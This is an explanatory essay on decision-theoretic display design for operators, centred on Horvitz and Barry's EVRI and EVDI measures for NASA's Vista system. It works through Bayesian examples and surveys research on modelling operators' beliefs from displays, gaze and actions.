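# Modelling an Operator's Beliefs and Actions for Adaptive Decision Support

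## Deciding what to show an operator, and why it requires a prediction

Adaptive decision support is the design of computer displays that change with the situation and the person watching them. That person, the operator, monitors a system such as a spacecraft or a badly injured patient and has to act on what the screen shows. Sensors produce far more data about these systems than anyone can read in a crisis, so the software has to choose which data to display.

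Designers can judge a display by how complete it is, how neat it is, or how good an action it leads the operator to take. The last test comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Applying it requires an estimate of the machine's condition and a prediction of what the operator would do after seeing each possible display.

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked through both parts for NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. Eric Horvitz was then at Microsoft Research, and Matthew Barry was a propulsion engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Their formulas calculate the gain from adding one more item to a screen and show where the prediction about the operator is used.

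### Vista at Mission Control

The formulas grew out of Vista, a project that started in 1991 to help the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. These engineers were responsible for the two large engines of the orbital maneuvering system (OMS), which the crew fired to enter and leave orbit, and three banks of smaller thrusters that steadied and steered the vehicle. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1993) described the engineers' screen as cluttered and static. A single page held the readings for every engine. To see how a tank's contents had been changing, an engineer had to call up another page, a large table of numbers.

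Clutter mattered because the engineer had to decide quickly. If something went wrong during a firing of the engines (a "burn"), the engineer had to let the burn run, stop it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Letting it run with a real engine problem could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Stopping short of the target velocity could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or make them miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere. There was no safe default, and hesitating had the same effect as letting the burn run. Horvitz and Barry also expected trouble because experimental psychology had found that people can hold only about five to nine separate items in mind at once. One study put the figure at two in surroundings full of distractions.

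The Vista team built a prototype, Vista-I, and then a working system, Vista-II, which went into service at Mission Control in 1993. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes how the working system ran. The program sorted each sensor value into a coarse category such as low, nominal or high, and computed the probability of every fault on a fixed list. From those probabilities it computed the worth of four possible actions: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. The engineers saw both sets of results as bar charts. The starting probabilities and the values of the outcomes came from surveys of all the flight controllers responsible for monitoring OMS burns.

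The program also managed the screen. It showed a summary of the diagnosis until the probability of any fault passed a threshold that the engineer could adjust, and then showed the full list instead. It enlarged the panels for a troubled engine and shrank those for healthy ones, but kept each panel in its place so that nobody had to hunt for it. The prototype had also ranked the suspected faults twice, once by probability and once by probability multiplied by the cost of delay, so that a less likely but more urgent fault could rise to the top of the second list.

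Rules like these depend on the faults and ignore whether the extra detail would change what the engineer does. A full page of readings about an almost certain fault is of little use to someone who has already decided to stop the burn. Emergency medicine has the same difficulty. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people with experience of resuscitation sketched displays for decisions about blood transfusion and neurosurgery. Their feedback led to three guidelines: highlight abnormalities, show trends in changing data, and keep the design clean and concise. The guidelines are sensible, but they conflict, since each added trend line makes a display less concise. A designer still needs some way to decide which trend lines to include.

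### Fault or bad sensor?

Much of the uncertainty in this work comes from the instruments. On 29 July 1985, one of the Shuttle Challenger's three main engines shut down on the way to orbit. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) traced the probable cause to two failed temperature sensors on a fuel pump. The second sensor had drifted upward enough to cross the safety limit, but not enough for the engine's controller to reject the reading as implausible, so the controller shut the engine down. Other data suggested that the pump was healthy, since its discharge pressures were normal and a valve that would have moved if the pump had been running hot had not moved.

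Minutes later a sensor on another engine failed, and the reading from that engine's one remaining sensor began to climb toward its limit. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the main engines, had seconds to decide whether the reading reflected a problem with the engine or only with the sensor. She called for the crew to disable the automatic shutdown, and Challenger reached orbit. Vista did not cover the main engines, but its models constantly had to make the same distinction.

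Vista's solution was a Bayesian network, which the Vista team also called a belief network. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table at each point of how likely each effect is given its causes. Murphy (1998), in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, explained the idea with a wet lawn that either rain or a sprinkler could have wetted. Each cause has a prior probability, which is its probability before anyone looks at the lawn. Once someone sees that the grass is wet, the network gives each cause a posterior probability, which takes that evidence into account. The posterior probability is 0.71 for rain and 0.43 for the sprinkler. These add up to more than 1 because both causes can be true at once. If the person then learns that it is raining, the probability of the sprinkler drops to 0.19, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass.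 Murphy called this "explaining away".

The network for an OMS engine contained the same pattern. The true pressure in the helium tank influenced two gauges, and each gauge's reading also depended on whether that gauge had failed. A low reading on one gauge could therefore be explained by a real loss of pressure or a broken gauge, and evidence that the gauge was broken lowered the probability of a real loss.

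An invented case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows the calculation in full. An operator is watching a burn, and one of two things has gone wrong: a tank is leaking or its pressure sensor is faulty. The prior probability of a leak is 0.2, so that of a sensor fault is 0.8, and the odds of a leak are 1 to 4. Now the pressure reading comes in low. Suppose that a low reading is six times as probable with a leak as with a faulty sensor, which might err in either direction. That factor of 6 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by it:

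odds of a leak = 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60

The computer also holds a trend plot, on which the readings swing regularly up and down. Tanks do not leak in waves, but sensors can fail that way; Horvitz and Barry mentioned a sinusoidal signal among the signs by which experienced engineers recognise a bad sensor. Give the oscillating trend a likelihood ratio of 1/12 for a leak. If the trend is fresh evidence and does not merely repeat what the low reading has already told, the same rule applies again:

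odds of a leak = 1.5 × 1/12 = 0.125, which is a probability of 0.11

Some mistakes are worse than others, so choosing an action requires more than probabilities. Decision theorists therefore give each combination of action and state a utility, a number for how good the result would be.

| | Sensor fault | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the burn | 100 | 0 |
| Halt the burn | 60 | 80 |

Continuing is ideal if only the sensor is broken and disastrous if the tank is leaking. Halting is tolerable either way, though it wastes a good burn if only the sensor is broken. An action's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. Given only the low reading, continuing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 and halting has 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72, so halting is better. Including the trend raises the expected utility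 of continuing to 88.9 and lowers that of halting to 62.2, so continuing is better. The two actions have equal expected utility when the probability of a leak is one third.

### The value of revealing what the computer already has

Horvitz and Barry built their first measure, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI), on this kind of reversal. It needs a gold-standard model, meaning the best available model of the system's probabilities and utilities. Let F stand for the full set of evidence in the computer, E for the part on display, H for a hypothesis about the state of the system, and u(A, H) for the utility of action A when H is true. The calculation begins by finding the action that looks best to someone who sees only E:

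best(E) = the action A with the largest Σ p(H|E) × u(A, H)

where Σ means a sum over all the hypotheses. It then scores that action with probabilities that take in everything the computer has:

score(A) = Σ p(H|F) × u(A, H)

The value of adding an item e to the display is the resulting change in score:

EVRI(e) = score(best(E + e)) − score(best(E))

Both actions should be scored on all the evidence the computer has, and it is easy to use only the evidence the operator sees by mistake. In the invented case, halting looks worth 72 to an operator who sees only the low reading, but it is worth only 62.2 once the trend is included. Showing the trend moves the operator from halting to continuing, which scores 88.9, so the EVRI of showing it is 88.9 − 62.2 = 26.7. An item that would not change the operator's action has an EVRI of zero, however interesting it may be.

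EVRI differs from the more familiar value of information, which is calculated before anyone knows a test's result and so averages over all the results the test might give. A display manager (the part of the software that chooses what to show) already has the result. Recent work has mostly used the averaged kind. For instance, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a signal as the expected improvement in payoff when an idealised agent gets the signal in addition to some baseline information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that such a value can never be negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a useless signal.

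EVRI has no such floor. Consider what a perfectly rational operator would do with each of the four displays that the invented case allows.

| On display | Probability of a leak | Continue | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 80 | 64 | Continue |
| Low reading | 0.60 | 40 | 72 | Halt |
| Trend | 0.02 | 98.0 | 60.4 | Continue |
| Both | 0.11 | 88.9 | 62.2 | Continue |

Showing only the low reading on a blank screen has an EVRI of −26.7. The reading is accurate and relevant, but without the hidden item that would put it in context, it leads the operator away from the action that the full evidence supports. A new item must complete the evidence for a rational operator to be certain not to lose by seeing it.

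Horvitz and Barry proposed a shortcut, which was to look for the smallest set of evidence that still leads to the gold-standard action. In the table's example that set is empty, because an operator with a blank screen continues, which is correct. But the operator is right only by luck, and one glance at the gauge would change that decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), which studies how finely an expert's forecast should divide up the possible outcomes, distinguishes the simplest forecast that leads to the fully informed decision from the simplest one whose decision no further detail would overturn. If we apply the same two tests to displays, the blank screen passes only the first, weaker one. The trend alone passes both, since adding the low reading raises the probability of a leak to no more than 0.11. The stronger test seems better for a control room,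 because operators also pick up information from colleagues and other screens. Horvitz and Barry may have had something similar in mind when they suggested pairing a minimal display with an easy way to call up anything else.

The calculation so far ignores the time the operator spends reading. To account for it, Horvitz and Barry made utility depend on the delay before action as well, written u(A, H, t), and let the delay grow with the amount of information displayed. The net value of an item is then the score of the action taken later with it, minus the score of the action taken sooner without it. If the seconds spent on the trend plot lowered every utility in the example by the same amount, the plot would be worth showing as long as that amount stayed below 26.7. In practice, delay seldom affects every utility equally. A leak gets worse while the operator reads and a broken sensor does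 not, so delay can change which action is best as well as how good it is.

Finding the best display would mean comparing every subset of the evidence, and twenty sensor readings have more than a million subsets. Horvitz and Barry recommended cruder searches that weigh one item or one ready-made panel at a time. These are fast but can miss items that are useful only when shown together. The team used EVRI even more cautiously in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, which kept everything on the screen and coloured the critical items so that engineers would read them first.

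### When the operator is not the model

EVRI makes the strong assumption that an operator who sees E will take the action best(E). Barry and colleagues made the same assumption in Vista-II, where they displayed the expected utilities and assumed the flight controller would pick the action with the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between using expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide and using it as an account of how they do decide. EVRI uses a theory of how people should decide to predict what an operator will do. That prediction may be accurate enough for an experienced controller, but a trainee may not know what an oscillating trend means, or may be too frightened of a leak to act on it.

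Horvitz and Barry's second measure, the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), drops the assumption. It treats the operator's action as a chance variable: from the display manager's side, what the operator does next is an uncertain event, like the failure of a valve, and each possible action has some probability given what is on the screen. In place of the single action best(E) there is now a whole distribution, p(A|E). Leaving reading time aside,

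EVDI(e) = Σ p(A|E + e) × score(A) − Σ p(A|E) × score(A)

where the sums run over the actions. The full version gives each score the delay that goes with its display. Nothing else changes. The gold-standard model still does the scoring, so an operator's mistaken beliefs affect what the operator is likely to do and have no influence on how good the result is. If the operator is certain to choose best(E) every time, the formula gives back EVRI.

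With only two actions, the EVDI of the trend in the invented case is 26.7 multiplied by the rise in the probability that the operator continues. If a trainee would halt with or without the plot, the rise is zero, and the plot does harm once reading time is counted. If a trainee thinks the swings indicate something worse than a leak, they become less likely to continue, so the EVDI is negative even if reading takes no time. EVRI is 26.7 in all these cases. EVDI and EVRI can therefore lead to different decisions about whether to show the plot, and the difference is due entirely to p(A|E).

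*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the difference matters outside invented cases. It defines the value of a piece of information as the error rate of human decisions without it minus the error rate with it. The researchers used existing records in which different people had judged the same cases with and without help from a machine-learning model. When people sorted legitimate from fraudulent emails, their accuracy was about 79% without the model's verdict and 76% with it. An ideal reasoner would have lost nothing from seeing the verdict. When people named the contents of noisy images, a short list of likely labels raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. The researchers then trained a program to predict where the verdict would improve a person's answer. When the program could show the verdict for at most about 30% of the emails, accuracy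 reached 81%.

That approach avoids modelling the operator's mind, but it needs records of many decisions made both with and without each kind of help, which nobody has for engine failures in orbit. The same researchers also ran two experiments, with 545 participants in total, which suggest that people's responses depend on more than what a display contains. In the email task, people followed the model's output 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% of the time when the software showed it unprompted. The image task showed no clear difference. An action model fitted to operators who look things up for themselves may therefore mispredict what they will do when the same evidence appears without a request.

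A method may also need such a prediction but assume that it is already available. The scheme of Hudson and colleagues rewards pairs of AI forecasters for finding the simplest forecast that preserves a decision, and it assumes that the forecasters know the rule the decision maker uses to turn forecasts into actions. In the terms used for displays, this is assuming that p(A|E) is already known.

At Mission Control, Horvitz and Barry found EVRI more suitable for live monitoring, because only experts made decisions in real time and the gold-standard assumption was least far-fetched for them. They proposed EVDI for training and education, where the gap between the learner and the model is what matters, but said it would take more engineering. Experts can write down p(A|E) directly only by working through many situations one by one. The team therefore asked the people who trained propulsion engineers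 to build models of what a trainee would think was wrong after seeing a set of readings. Such a model still does not give p(A|E), because two trainees who both put the probability of a leak at 0.6 may do different things. Horvitz and Barry warned that "we cannot assume that users combine their beliefs in a coherent, decision-theoretic manner".

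## Estimating what an operator believes from what was displayed

Horvitz and Barry explored two ways of getting p(A|E) from expert trainers. Trainers could estimate the action probabilities directly, for instance by saying that a new trainee who saw a certain screen would halt the burn seven times in ten. Or they could draw a Bayesian network of what a trainee thinks causes what. A computer could then use the network to calculate how probable the trainee would consider each fault after seeing any screen.

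The network gives only the operator's beliefs, so predicting actions takes a further step, but Horvitz and Barry thought this route could be more efficient than predicting actions directly from the display. Suppose a screen has room for ten readings, each of which is low, nominal, high or hidden. There are 4^10 possible screens, just over a million, and a direct model needs action probabilities for every one. In a network, each reading needs only a table that covers its own causes. If a reading depends on the true pressure (low, nominal or high) and on whether its sensor works, the table has six rows, so ten such readings need sixty. Hidden readings add no work, since beliefs can be calculated from whichever readings are on the screen.

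### Pruning the gold-standard network

The trainers were comfortable building these networks and found it easiest to prune the gold-standard network. They removed the distinctions and dependencies they thought a trainee's picture of the engine lacked, then reassessed the probabilities. A distinction is a difference between two states. For example, an expert distinguishes a sensor that drifts upward from one that oscillates, while a trainee may know only that sensors fail. A dependency is an arrow in the diagram, such as one from a failed sensor to an oscillating trend.

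In the invented case of the leaking tank or faulty sensor, the low reading had raised the probability of a leak to 0.60, and the gold-standard model gave the oscillating trend a likelihood ratio of 1/12. If the trainer deletes the arrow from sensor faults to oscillation, that ratio becomes 1. The plot then tells the trainee nothing, and belief in a leak stays at 0.60. A more likely trainee half understands the plot: they have heard that odd-looking trends can mean a bad sensor, but do not know that tanks never leak in waves. The trainer would keep the arrow for this trainee and weaken it, say to a likelihood ratio of 1/2:

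odds of a leak = 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43

In the gold-standard model, the probability of a leak is 0.11. Continuing and halting have equal expected utility when this probability is one third, so a trainee who believes it is 0.43, and whose utilities match the model's, would still prefer to halt. The plot has moved the trainee's belief in the right direction, but not far enough to change the decision.

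A pruned network can also represent a trainee who is too confident. If two gauges share a power supply and the trainee does not know it, he or she will mistake a voltage dip that lowers both readings for two separate signs of a leak. In either case the pruned network still applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so it can represent mistaken ideas about tanks and sensors but not mistakes in weighing the evidence.

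Horvitz and Barry wrote only one sentence about the accuracy of these networks, reporting that tests had validated the models as "performing like users at some level of training or experience". They did not report how many trainees or cases the tests involved, or how large the errors were. The standard is also loose, because a network that is wrong about every trainee in the current class might still perform like someone with more or less training. Horvitz and Barry hoped that new methods for learning Bayesian networks from data would reduce the modelling effort.

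In *Display Techniques for Pilot Interactions with Intelligent Avionics*, Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre (1987) questioned operators directly rather than relying on a trainer's second-hand account of what trainees think. They led three experienced Air Force pilots through a typical strike mission, introduced new threats as it went on, and asked the pilots how they were thinking about the situation and its uncertainties. They then designed displays to fit the answers, and the same three pilots rated each display's features from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad). Because such ratings measure whether pilots like a display, the designers could still have been wrong about what the pilots believed.

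### Shown, seen, understood and remembered

A pruned network takes the contents of the screen as its input, as if the operator had read all of it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Its three levels are, in order, perceiving things, comprehending them and projecting what will happen next. Memory matters too, because an operator who read a gauge a minute ago has to act on what they recall of it.

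The leak example shows how much depends on these steps. In every row of this table, the screen is the same and displays both the low reading and the trend plot.

| What the operator took in | Odds of a leak | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading only | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Both, with the trend half understood | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Both, with the trend fully understood | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Trend only, half understood | 0.125 | 0.11 |

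An operator might be in the first row because they never looked at the plot, looked but could not interpret it, or have forgotten it. A brighter colour might help someone who never looked, but someone who cannot interpret the plot needs training. The trainee in the last row has missed the low reading and underrates the trend. These two errors cancel to give exactly the gold-standard probability, so the trainee would do well in this case but badly in the next.

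*Towards a Bayesian Model of Data Visualization Cognition* (2017) proposed judging a chart by the gap between the belief it should produce under Bayes' rule and the belief people report after seeing it. For the trainee at 0.43, the gap is 0.32. This measure is useful, but it doesn't show which step went wrong, and it is zero for the trainee in the last row.

Operators can also see a reading, understand it and refuse to believe it. Wang and Pinto describe an analysis of the crash of Air France flight 447 that used a formal logic with degrees of belief. It reached the same conclusion as the investigators, that the crew trusted none of their displays in the last moments of the flight. In terms of the leak example, an operator who thinks a gauge is worthless gives its reading a likelihood ratio of 1. The investigators' conclusion was already known, which made this a much easier test than predicting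 a crew's beliefs in advance. Wang and Pinto found very little other work that modelled what operators know or believe, compared with the amount on their tasks and workload.

The usual way to find out what an operator has taken in is to ask. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main tools: SAGAT, which pauses the task at intervals to question the person about the situation, and surveys given after the task. Both suit a simulator, but nobody can pause a real burn to question the flight controller, so a system that adapts during the burn has to estimate the answers from what it can observe.

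### Where operators look

Some models predict attention from the layout of the display and the nature of the task. Wang and Pinto describe one called SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value), which its developers built for pilots and others extended to drivers. An area attracts more attention if it stands out, if the person expects to find something new there and if the information is worth having, and less if it takes effort to reach. Before Vista, an engineer who wanted a trend had to call up another page, which takes a lot of effort, so a model like SEEV would predict few looks at trends. SEEV needs no eye tracker, only estimates of the four quantities for each area.

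Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, checked a computational model of visual attention against a meta-analysis of earlier studies on pilots who failed to notice unexpected events that mattered for safety. Such failures have contributed to many accidents, particularly when the event was inconspicuous and away from the centre of the pilot's vision. The comparison is a sensible test of whether a model predicts noticing, but not of whether it predicts how a pilot interprets an event after noticing it.

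Cameras can replace some of the prediction with measurement. The system in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses one camera facing the driver and another facing the road. It maps the direction of the driver's gaze onto the view ahead, then uses each object's type and how close the gaze falls to its edge to pick the object the driver is probably looking at. The system might pick out a particular cyclist, but it doesn't measure whether the driver has realised that the cyclist is about to turn.

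When a display manager has only a probability that the operator looked at a display, averaging the operator's possible beliefs can give a misleading prediction of what they will do. Suppose a fully trained operator has read the low pressure and has a 0.7 chance of looking at the trend plot. Their belief in a leak is then 0.11 with probability 0.7 and 0.60 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.26, below the one-third threshold for halting the burn, which suggests that the operator will continue it. But an operator who acts on expected utility will halt it three times in ten. The display manager therefore has to keep both possible beliefs and compute an action for each.

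### Beliefs that go out of date

An operator's beliefs also become less accurate while the operator looks away, because the world keeps changing. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) models a driver who divides attention between the road and a task inside the car. While the driver's eyes are off the road, an internal simulator estimates where the car has gone. The simulator does not include the random disturbances that affect the steering, and it adds errors of its own, so its estimate drifts from the car's true position. When the driver looks up, the new belief is a weighted sum of the simulator's prediction and a noisy observation.

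With invented numbers, suppose the car was in the middle of its lane when the driver looked down and has since drifted half a metre to the right. The simulator still puts it in the middle. The driver looks up, sees the car where it really is, and gives that observation a weight of 0.6 and the prediction a weight of 0.4:

believed position = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 metres to the right

The driver now believes the car is 20 centimetres closer to the middle than it is. If the car stays where it is, a second observation brings the belief to 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42 metres. A brief glance therefore corrects only part of the error. The model also tracks the driver's uncertainty, which helps determine how attention should shift between the road and the other task.

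Estimating a real driver's belief this way would require knowing when the driver looked up, how the car moved and how much weight this driver gives to a glance. Cameras and sensors can supply the timing and the movement, but the weight has to come from fitting the model to people's behaviour. A match between predicted and actual glances would support the belief estimate only indirectly, because different beliefs can lead to the same glance.

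Kolb and colleagues tracked a person's out-of-date beliefs about where objects are, for a robot that shares the person's house. The robot keeps two maps of object locations, one with its own estimates and one with its estimates of what the person believes. Whenever it sees the person, it works out their likely route since the last sighting and which objects would have been in view along the way. It updates those objects on the map of the person's beliefs and leaves the rest where the person last saw them. The inputs are a depth camera, the robot's own location and a starting map of the house. The robot estimates gaze direction from the person's hips and shoulders because head angle is hard to detect from across a room.

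The researchers tested this in a simulated house whose owner comes home to find that most things have been moved. They measured the error as the average distance between the robot's estimate of where the owner believed each object was and where the owner actually believed it was. Even when nothing had moved, the error was just under 0.25 metres, which they attributed to the simulator's limits. The owner was a simulated character with perfect perception provided by the simulator, so the test covered what a person could have seen from where they stood, but not misreading or forgetting. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but only as a demonstration.

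The same approach would be simpler in a control room, where the gauges stay in place and only their values change. The program would record the value each gauge showed when the operator last looked at it and treat that value as the operator's belief. Kolb and colleagues' robot also chose what to tell the person. It listed the objects whose locations the person was probably wrong about, and a language model picked those relevant to the person's next activity, such as cooking. EVDI is a stricter standard because a wrong belief about something relevant matters only if it leads to a worse action.

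### From gaze to judgement

The most direct check on a belief model is to ask people what they concluded from a display and compare their answers with the model's. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment*, did this in four eye-tracking experiments with 421 participants, who judged how strongly two variables in a scatterplot were correlated. One experiment used artificial data, another used real data, and two varied the format of the plot. The researchers then gave a Bayesian model the information each person had looked at. The model predicted people's judgements with high accuracy, including known biases such as underestimating the strength of correlations. He and colleagues concluded that people learn optimally from the points they attend to, but go wrong because those points are a biased sample.

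An earlier pair of experiments shows how such a model works. Zhang, He and Bhatia (2022), in *Information sampling explains Bayesian learners’ biases in correlation judgment*, showed 109 students, and then another 103, a series of 40 scatterplots for three seconds each. Every plot had 100 points. In the first experiment people's eyes came to rest on about six or seven places per plot, mostly near the middle of the cloud. The model gave each point a weight that fell with its distance d from where the eye was resting:

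weight = α × exp(−β × d²)

With β at 10, the highest value the researchers tried, a point half a unit from the centre of gaze has 8% of the weight of a point at the centre. The model then fitted a line to the weighted points by Bayesian regression, with a prior expectation of a moderate correlation, and estimated the strength of the correlation from the result.

The middle of a long, tilted cloud of points is rounder than the whole, so someone who looks mainly at the middle will see a weaker relationship than the data contain. The model underestimated correlations for this reason. When β is zero, every point counts equally and the bias disappears. The model also reproduced people's tendency to underestimate correlations more when the plot was wide than when it was tall. However, it could distinguish correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which people could hardly tell apart.

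These studies compare predictions with real people's judgements, which makes them better evidence than a simulated householder or a trainer's approval. It is less clear that biased looking causes the errors. In *VGG-19 Displays Human-like Biases in Statistical Judgment from Visual Graphs*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to estimate correlations from tens of thousands of scatterplots labelled with their true correlations. The network had no data about human judgements or eye movements, yet it overestimated weak correlations and underestimated stronger ones, as people do. Across 88 plots from two of the experiments by He and colleagues, its errors correlated with people's at about 0.63. Something in the pictures may therefore produce part of the bias. But the network's last layers relied on much the same regions that people looked at, so the two explanations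 may overlap.

In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, 3,943 people judged whether noisy graphs went up or down, and extra points did not make them slower. They seem to have taken in the points as a whole, which also counts against any model in which people collect points one at a time. The weighting formula can partly accommodate this result, since it gives points at the edge of vision a small weight instead of none.

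More importantly, experts reading a pressure trend already have opinions, unlike students reading unlabelled dots. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, 70 people read scatterplots of meaningful pairs of variables, such as commuting time and stress. Their existing beliefs biased the correlations they reported, and the bias persisted when they later drew the plots from memory. Earlier work described in *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* found that gaze predicted the size of this kind of bias only during the first 1.5 seconds of viewing. After that, eye movements may be of little use for estimating how much an existing belief is biasing the judgement.

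Beliefs also affect where people look. In *Decision-making trades off learned and perceived information*, participants could choose between options using values they had already learned or keep gathering information by eye. The more strongly the learned values favoured one option, the less likely participants were to keep looking. An operator who is sure of a leak after the low reading might therefore never look at the trend plot that would change their mind. A belief model that treats looking as independent of belief would not account for this.

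A model that needs a gaze record has a timing problem, because EVDI has to be calculated before the display appears and the record exists only afterwards. He and colleagues partly solved this by building a second model that simulates how people sample a plot. Combined with the Bayesian model, it reproduced all the patterns in people's judgements. The image network of Ding and colleagues avoids the problem because it needs only the picture. Either approach could in principle compare two versions of a plot before anyone sees them. A live gaze record would still be useful for the next decision, such as whether to highlight a plot that the operator has ignored.

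### Reading a machine's explanation

Vista showed engineers the computer's conclusions as well as the readings, so a belief model for such a display has to cover how people interpret a machine's output. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a model of this kind for explanations of AI predictions. Their participants saw five attributes of a case, such as the alcohol content and pH of a wine, and guessed which of two labels an AI model had given it. Some saw no explanation, some saw importance scores, which show how much each attribute mattered, and others saw attribution scores, which also show which label each attribute favoured.

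The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud. Everyone shown attribution scores ended up roughly adding them together. Students shown importance scores reasoned in more varied ways. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important attributes, while others guessed which way each attribute pointed and then added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the attributes' values, which is a mistake because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Some students got confused and stopped using the explanation.

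CoAX turns each of these strategies into a small program that, where it has to recall earlier cases, draws on a model of memory. The influence of a past case on the present guess is

influence = exp(−α × distance) / √(time since the person saw it)

where distance measures how different the two cases are and α sets how much that matters. A case from four minutes ago has half the influence of an equally similar one from a minute ago, and cases that have faded past a threshold drop out. This makes CoAX unusual among these models in representing forgetting as well as misunderstanding. Its inputs are the cases and explanations a person has seen, the order in which they came, and enough of that person's answers to estimate their strategy and settings.

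Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoAX to the choices of 335 people recruited online and compared it with three standard machine-learning models. When people had importance scores, CoAX gave the labels they chose a geometric mean probability of about 0.68, against 0.55 for the best of the other models. With attribution scores, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65. CoAX had less of an advantage on BIC, a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable settings and on which lower is better. It led narrowly with importance scores, by 25.8 to 27.0, but with attribution scores it scored 25.7, worse than two of the other models, which scored 22.3 and 21.3. All these scores measure how well CoAX fits choices that people have already made, whereas an adaptive display needs to predict their next choice.

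Designers can still learn from the estimated strategies. When importance scores were displayed, a strategy that ignored them was the best fit for 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. When attribution scores were displayed, the only strategies that appeared were adding them up and guessing at random. The format of a display seems to affect how people reason as well as what they know. If that holds for engineers, the trainee's likelihood ratio of 1/2 applies only to the trend plot as drawn, and a trainer would have to reassess it if the same readings appeared in a table.

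It is harder to tell whether CoAX estimates people's beliefs correctly, because the researchers recorded only which label each person picked. Someone who was 51% sure of a label would have given the same answer as someone who was 95% sure of it.

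## Inferring what an operator believes from what the operator does

A model that infers an operator's beliefs from what the display showed often leaves several possibilities open, because the operator may not have looked at a plot or understood it. The operator's next action can narrow them down. For example, an operator who lets a burn continue probably does not think the tank is leaking.

Working backward requires a list of beliefs the operator might hold, each with a prior probability, and a model of choice that gives the probability of each action under each belief. Bayes' rule combines them:

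p(belief | action) ∝ p(action | belief) × p(belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

In the invented leak case, suppose the screen shows both the low reading and the oscillating trend, and the operator halts the burn even though the full evidence favours continuing. The table below starts with three equally likely explanations of what the operator took in. The chances of halting are also invented, and they are not 0 or 1 because people sometimes act against their own beliefs. The logit rule is one way to calculate such chances.

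| What the operator took in | Belief in a leak | Chance of halting | Probability after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading only | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| Both, with the trend half understood | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Both, with the trend fully understood | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

The halt makes it unlikely that the operator fully understood the trend. The halt is much weaker evidence about whether they overlooked the plot or misread it, since both mistakes usually lead to halting.

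### Bayesian theory of mind

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) treats this ability as the calculation above, extended to desires and to sequences of actions. In one example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known it was closed and come to use the return box.

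The model assumes that a person notices most of what is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually takes the action with the best balance of expected reward and effort. An observer can use the model to predict the person's path under many combinations of beliefs and desires, then assign more probability to the combinations that better predict the path the person actually took.

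In the experiment, a student is looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Walking past the first truck suggests that the student hoped to find something better, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck was not better. The student therefore probably likes Mexican food best and set out thinking the Mexican truck might be in the other spot, although that truck never appears.

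In a control room, as elsewhere, searching for information is especially informative about a person's beliefs. Suppose the operator who halted the burn now opens the trend plot at full size. If the chance of doing so is 0.4 for an operator who had not seen the plot and 0.1 for one who had, the probabilities in the table change from 0.500, 0.375 and 0.125 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Together, the halt and the search make it fairly clear that the operator had missed the plot.

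Baker and colleagues showed animations of such paths to 16 people, who rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had first believed about the hidden spot. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlation for beliefs was only 0.11 in a version that assumed the student knew where every truck was, and 0.39 in a version in which the student never learned from what they saw. The researchers thought beliefs were harder to infer because actions often point directly to a goal. For example, reaching for a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in the glass.

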